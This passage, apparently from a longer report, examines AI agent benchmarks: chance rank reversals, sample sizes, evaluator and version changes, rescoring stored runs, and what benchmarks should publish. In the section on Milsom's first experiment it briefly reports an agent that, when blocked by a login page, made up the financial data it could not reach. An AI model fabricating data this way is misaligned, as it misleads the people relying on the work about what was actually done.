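When two agents are nearly tied on both metrics, each can rank first on one by chance. To show a real reversal, a study needs to find one agent significantly ahead on the first metric and the other significantly ahead on the second. The opening example would show a real reversal if the same pattern continued over many more tasks.

Most of the changes of leader above involve differences that could be due to chance. In RubricAtlas, Claude's overall lead over GLM is 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, and GLM's lead on consensus questions is 0.3 points. In JoyFrontBench, Qwen succeeded in 121 of 210 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 117. In the consulting benchmark, o3's lead over Gemini on the combined score isn't significant, and neither is any difference in acceptance rates.

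*ClawMark* is a slightly stronger case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads by 1.2 points on the weighted score, while Claude Opus 4.6 leads by six completed tasks. The six-task lead would be statistically significant only if Opus completed every task that Sonnet did, and 1.2 points is a small lead for a single run of 100 tasks.

An agent's lead can also be significant on one metric and not on another without the ranking reversing. In the consulting benchmark, o3 led Claude by 22.9 points on the combined score (*p* = 0.001), but by only 11 to 9 on accepted answers (*p* = 0.82). Few answers from any agent were good enough to be accepted, so comparing acceptance rates had little chance of detecting a difference.

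Changing the metric usually affects the size of a lead more than it affects which agent is ahead. Changing the evaluator can have the same effect. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026), asking the judge a different question cut one lead from 8.33 to 1.33 points without changing the order.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks needed depends on the gap between two agents and on how often they disagree. Suppose each agent attempts every task once, exactly one of them passes on a share *d* of the tasks, and their success rates differ by *g*. With *N* tasks, the standard error of the gap is

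√[ (*d* − *g*²) / *N* ]

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. The table gives the number of tasks at which the margin equals the gap.

| Gap between the agents | They disagree on 15% of tasks | They disagree on 40% of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | about 1,440 | about 3,840 |
| 5 points | about 230 | about 610 |
| 10 points | about 54 | about 150 |

These are minimums, because if the true gap is as shown, a benchmark of this size has only about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many tasks. Agents that mostly pass the same tasks are easier to compare and less likely to swap ranks when the metric changes.

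Running every task can be expensive. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) examines when a partial run would pick the same winner as the full benchmark. Huang replayed completed public results in hundreds of task orders. At each point in a replay, a statistical rule either chose a winner between two agents or left the pair undecided.

Huang counted a partial run as large enough if it gave the wrong result at most 5% of the time in either direction, left at most 25% of comparisons undecided, and almost always included each group of tasks, such as those from one software project, in roughly the right proportion.

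| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | about 90 |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | about 70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | about 450 |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | more than 95% | more than 285 |

On the two SWE-bench sets, the main problem was undecided comparisons. After a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, the rule made few wrong decisions only because it left 93.6% of the pairs undecided. The error rate alone would have made that partial run look excellent.

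How much of the benchmark is needed also depends on how large a lead matters. If a buyer would switch agents only for a lead of more than 5 points, 55% of SWE-bench Lite is enough, and for a lead of more than 10 points, 35% is enough. Relaxing the rule about task groups to let each group be one task short made 75% sufficient even with no minimum lead.

Running the cheapest tasks first worked badly on τ-bench. The cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% of the full amount, but they never covered the three subject areas properly. When the rule had to give a decision from those tasks, it missed four of the five cases in which one agent led another by more than 5 points.

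Huang's replay treats the full benchmark's winner as correct, even if it won by a single task. The replay can show how much of SWE-bench Lite someone needs to run to predict its final ranking, but not whether that ranking would hold on new tasks. By the formula above, if two agents get different results on 15% of the 300 tasks, their scores must differ by between 4 and 5 points before the full benchmark can show which is better.

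## Can scores be compared after the evaluators or tasks change?

Scores from two versions of a benchmark usually can't be compared directly, even for the same agent. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version of WorkBench, an office benchmark, and 57% on the corrected 2026 version. The corrections affected at most about 14% of the tasks, so, leaving aside chance differences between runs, the 8-point rise means a net gain on more than half of the affected tasks. An agent that scores 57% on the corrected version may therefore be no better than one that scored 49% on the original in 2024.

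### Milsom's first experiment

Milsom ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 12 finance tasks from TheAgentCompany and on the 12 new wealth-management tasks, using the same agent harness for both.

| | Original tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Share of points | 8/54 = 14.8% | 24/49 = 49.0% |
| Steps per run | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| Cost per run | $0.103 | $0.137 |

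The dissertation labels the second row "checkpoints passed", though it counts points.

Milsom credits the 34-point rise mainly to better evaluation. The new evaluators recompute the right answers, divide each task into smaller checks, and give credit for correct work even when the agent can't upload it. But the tasks and the agent's access to data also changed, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from the evaluators.

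Data access probably mattered a lot. On the original tasks, the agent often got a login page instead of the files and then gave up or made up the data. On the new tasks, it could fall back on the copies that Milsom had left in its workspace. The agent completed two tasks, Capital Gains and Portfolio Asset Allocation, and Milsom says the local copies helped with both. These tasks contributed 7 of the agent's 24 points. If it had scored zero on them because it lacked the files, its share would have been 17/49, or 35%, so data access on these two tasks alone could account for 14 of the 34 percentage points.

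Some of the changes to the evaluators should have lowered the score. A few of the original checks gave credit if a file existed or a keyword appeared in the log, whereas the new ones require correct contents. Allowing for harmless differences in formatting should have raised the score, and splitting a task into smaller checks can raise or lower it.

Milsom could have measured the effect of the evaluators by writing new-style checks for the 12 original tasks and applying them to the existing runs. If the share had risen from 15% to 25%, the evaluators would account for about 10 of the 34 points. If it had dropped to 10%, the new checks would be stricter, and the difference between the two sets of tasks would be about 39 points under the same checks. The published results are compatible with either outcome. Separating the effect of data access from that of task difficulty would require new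 runs of the original tasks, with copies of the files in the workspace.

### The same tasks with clearer instructions

Milsom's second experiment is easier to interpret because it uses the same 12 jobs and changes the instructions. The short briefs mostly describe the desired result. The detailed ones also specify which files to use, how to do the calculation, and what to deliver.

| | Short briefs | Detailed briefs |
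| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Share of points | 24/49 = 49.0% | 34/49 = 69.4% |
| Steps per run | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Cost per run | $0.137 | $0.124 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.82 | $0.37 |

The cost per run falls by only 10%, but the cost per completed task falls by more than half because the agent completes twice as many tasks.

Even here, the evaluators may have differed. Each of the 24 task versions has its own evaluator, and at least one pair of briefs requires different files. In the Trusts and Beneficiaries task, the agent compares the shares recorded for each beneficiary in two places. The short brief requires a table with three columns, while the detailed one adds a fourth for the difference. Either the two evaluators differ or they accept both formats, and the dissertation doesn't make clear which.

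This can't explain most of the improvement, though. Without that task, the agent goes from 23/45 (51%) to 31/45 (69%).

The small sample is a bigger problem. All ten extra points come from four tasks, with Asset Aggregation adding four and Pension Projection, Trusts and Beneficiaries, and the Net Worth Snapshot adding two each. The other eight tasks had no net change. If none of them changed individually, a two-sided sign test on the four improvements gives *p* = 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. Both newly completed tasks are among the four, and if a second attempt failed both, the cost per completed task would return to $0.74.

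The detailed briefs helped on tasks where the agent had trouble finding the right data, while the three tasks that involved messages or meetings stayed at 5 of 14 points. This pattern makes it reasonable to believe that the instructions helped, but 12 tasks are too few to measure by how much.

### Inspect's port of TheAgentCompany

Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks for the Inspect framework, has been porting Xu and colleagues' TheAgentCompany in stages, and its version can score some tasks in two ways. The `original` mode follows the old evaluators as closely as possible, including their known faults. Some of these evaluators fail correct answers over small formatting differences, and one requires results that aren't part of the task. The `improved` mode is meant to fix such problems. In an SQL exercise, for example, `original` requires the agent's file to match the reference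 exactly, while `improved` uses an LLM judge to assess the same output.

Keeping both modes is a good idea, because anyone can apply the old and new evaluators to the same work. But the port's documentation has an easily misread table that compares 34 of its tasks with a published run of the original benchmark. Here are four rows, with a last column that converts the published score into a point share.

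| Task | Published run | Port | Published run, as a point share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create an SQLite database | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Find a meeting time | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sort résumés | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Validate expenses | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The published run uses TheAgentCompany's half-and-half score, which gives an unfinished task only half the share of points the agent earned, while the port reports the full share. The agents therefore made equal progress in the first three rows, and the published run did better on the expenses task despite its lower printed score.

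The documentation for the original scoring script, All Hands' *evaluation.benchmarks.the_agent_company.scripts.summarise_results*, gives the same formula. An April draft of the port of the benchmark by Xu and colleagues lists the raw points. The published run earned 7 of 8 points on the SQLite task, so the formula gives 7/8 × 0.5 = 0.4375, which rounds to 0.44. A note in the draft suggests the leaderboard's 0.44 might be a mistake, but it is correct under the leaderboard's formula.

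The mismatch makes a large difference to the averages over all 34 tasks:

| Metric | Published run (Claude Sonnet 4) | Port (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As printed | 22% | 36% |
| Half-and-half score for both | 22% | 24% |
| Point share for both | 29% | 36% |
| Tasks completed | 5 of 34 | 4 of 34 |

Haiku's apparent lead shrinks by about half when both columns use point shares, and it almost disappears with the half-and-half score. Sonnet is ahead on completed tasks.

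These conversions are approximate. The port gives a score of 0.83 for a task that was worth seven points in the original, but no whole number of points out of seven rounds to 0.83. Five out of six does round to 0.83, so the port may count checks instead of points.

Even with both columns on the same metric, this isn't a fair comparison of the two models. They ran in different agent harnesses, which can matter as much as the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified from changing the harness alone. In the port, the agent's own model also acts as the judge by default, so changing the agent can change the evaluator too. The commands listed for Haiku's results use the `improved` mode for two of the tasks. With this many differences, we can't tell what caused the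 remaining seven points.

Haiku's own results also changed between the two versions of the page. On the ten tasks that both list, its average rose from 22% in April to 44% in the later version, even though the model, commands and version label (1-A) were the same. The rise could be due to chance, since the commands don't specify repeated runs, or to changes in the code.

According to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, results with the same version number are comparable. That rule is useful for code changes, but it isn't enough when the user can choose between two evaluators within one version. The scoring mode then needs to be recorded with each result.

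### Scoring the same runs again

If only the evaluators and the metric have changed, nobody has to run the agents again to separate the two effects. The procedure is:

1. Keep everything the evaluators need from each run, including the final files, the state of the applications and the log.
2. Apply the old evaluator to the stored runs and check that it gives the published verdicts.
3. Apply the new evaluator to the same runs, list every verdict that changed, and read a sample of them by hand.
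4. Calculate both the old and the new metric from each set of verdicts.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, each with four requirements worth one point. Under the old evaluator, it meets all four requirements on two tasks, three requirements on four tasks, and one requirement on four tasks, for a total of 24 points. The new evaluator passes three requirements that the old one wrongly failed, each on a different task where the agent had earned three points. The benchmark also changes its score from the share of tasks fully completed to the share of points earned.

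| | Full completion | Point share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old evaluator | 2/10 = 20% | 24/40 = 60% |
| New evaluator | 5/10 = 50% | 27/40 = 67.5% |

The published score goes from 20% to 67.5%, although the agent did nothing differently.

How the 47.5 points divide between the evaluator and the metric depends on which changes first. Changing the evaluator first adds 30 points, and the metric then adds 17.5. Changing the metric first adds 40 points, and the evaluator then adds only 7.5. Corrected verdicts raise the score much more under full completion here because each one completes a task. Averaging the two orders would give 18.75 points to the evaluator and 28.75 to the metric, but publishing all four numbers is simpler and more informative.

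Now suppose a newer agent earns 30 of the 40 points under the new evaluator, and the benchmark publishes its score as 75%. Its share of the points is 7.5 percentage points higher than the older agent's. If its 30 points come from five finished tasks and five half-finished ones, the two agents are tied on full completion. Someone who sees only the old 20% and the new 75% would think that agents had improved enormously.

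Inspect already supports most of this. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that a user can apply a different scorer to a stored log, and that by default Inspect adds the new scores beside the old ones.

The procedure works only if someone kept the agents' work. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a study of automatically built benchmarks, could not test deliberately broken graders on old results because nobody had stored the code changes that the agents submitted. The models had to attempt 56 tasks again.

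Step 2 can turn up problems even when the records exist. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 stored runs of τ-bench's airline tasks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The evaluator carries out the reference solution itself to find out what the database should look like, and in 68% of the records the evaluator's actions had ended up in the list of the agent's actions. On tasks whose reference solution has at least two actions, replaying the stored list reproduced the recorded verdict in only 70% of cases. After Liu removed the evaluator's actions, agreement rose to 92%.

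### New evaluators on old tau2-bench runs

Liu also rescored stored runs with four versions of tau2-bench's evaluation software. By combining different versions of the evaluator code and the task data, Liu could see which of the two had changed the scores.

In the banking tasks, all of the change came from the evaluator code. The new version changed results only from fail to pass, as its developers had said it would. It still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs of agents on the leaderboard and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A correct, well-documented fix that only raises scores can still change the ranking, because some agents lost more points to the old faults than others.

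Fourteen of the 50 airline tasks had new criteria. When Liu applied these to 800 old runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Individual models lost up to 7 points or gained up to 2.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks. The release notes listed the fixes but included no warning that old and new scores weren't comparable.

The telecom tasks show why someone should read the changed verdicts. Four files came from a variant in which the agent also uses the customer's tools. The new software did not detect this variant and rebuilt the situation without those tools, so every action that needed them failed. It printed warnings about individual actions but finished normally, and the four scores dropped by 59 to 82 points. A similar file that the software did detect kept its original score, so Liu could trace the problem to the detection step.

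Replacing an LLM judge can also shift every score without changing the agents' ranking. In *Benchmark Factory*, a judge from a different model family ranked the agents identically but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. This is harmless if the benchmark grades every agent with the new judge, but it is a serious problem if a company only uses agents that score at least 80% and the judge changes between two tests.

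### When the tasks have changed

Scoring old runs again doesn't work if the change would have affected what the agent did. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found problems in 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them for version 2.1. One task asked agents to speed up a database query, and the tests failed any agent that altered the database file at all, which the instructions hadn't forbidden. The repair added this restriction to the instructions, but the old runs can't show what an agent would have done if it had known about it. Nor can they show the effect of other repairs, which gave agents more memory or time, or fixed software packages that had changed since the benchmark's release.

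Buchanan and colleagues therefore ran the same 19 agents on both versions. The line that best fits the results is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

so an agent with 60% on the old version would be expected to get about 64.5% on the new one. But this is a poor way to convert an individual score. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code finished more than 7 points above the line and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones, and making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that can't solve hard tasks. The overall rankings were still very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958.

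*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) calls such repeated tests "bridge" evaluations. It proposes linking two versions' scores in one series only if the agents tested on both shift by similar amounts and their ranking stays stable. By that standard, a chart could show that the order of agents on Terminal-Bench stayed mostly the same after the repairs, but it shouldn't join scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 in a single line.

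A team that wants to compare only two models has a cheaper option. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends either running the old model on the new version or running the new model on the old version. It illustrates this with made-up results for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where an update gave agents more time:

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
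| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Comparing GPT-4o's old score with GPT-5's new one gives a gap of 4.6 points. On the same version, the gap is 3.1 or 3.5 points. (The standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points, so none of these gaps would mean much.)

Rerunning the old model on the new version of the benchmark is usually better, since that version presumably has fewer faults. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the only way to get a direct comparison is to run the new model on the old version.

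More time can have a much larger effect than in this example. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4, so the gap was due more to speed than to which problems the agents could solve.

### What a benchmark should publish

Because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard published its logs, Liu could find a large error without running any agents. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the leaderboard's general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for the benchmark. The evaluator ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently. Only 51% of its runs were graded, compared with 98% for the other agent, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose agent's score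 rose from 30% to 43%, which tied the other agent's.

Part of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a database change, the gain was smaller, from 28% to 33%. But 23 of the ungraded runs had made the required change and should have passed.

Readers who saw only the two scores would have had no reason to suspect this. Publishing the share of runs that the evaluator graded would have made it obvious.

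For others to be able to repeat the comparisons in this section, a benchmark should publish:

- the final files, application state and log of each run, with a label on every action to show whether the agent, the simulated user or the evaluator took it
- the original verdict on each requirement and the points it carries, as well as the task scores
- the exact version of the tasks, data and evaluator code, and the model, instructions and scoring mode of any LLM judge
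- the agent's model and harness, the number of runs per task, the limits on time, tokens and steps, and whether a failed verdict gives the agent another attempt
- the formula for each metric, with the number of runs that were graded, ungraded or left out
- the token counts and prices behind each cost
- after any change, a list of the verdicts that differ and the scores of a few shared agents under both versions

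Several groups already recommend parts of this list. Krsteski and colleagues want benchmarks to report individual verdicts beside the overall results, so that readers can see how much a score depends on the scoring rule. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises fixing each dataset to an exact version and designing metrics that don't depend on one scorer, so that the metric or the scorer can be replaced without changing the other. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires a new version number whenever a change to the scoring, data, prompts or settings could affect the results.

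The token counts matter because reported costs can be wrong too. Srinivasan and Menzies found few accounting errors on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but Liu found that the software had counted tokens exactly twice in 70 of 134 logged runs, because it recorded the same model call at two levels and added both. It counted them correctly in another 46, so adjusting every cost by the same factor would not fix the comparison between agents.

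Publishing all this requires storage and some care to protect test answers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts its logs, presumably to keep the answers out of training data, and provides a script to decrypt them. Its maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the affected pages, but by early November they hadn't corrected the scores and costs.
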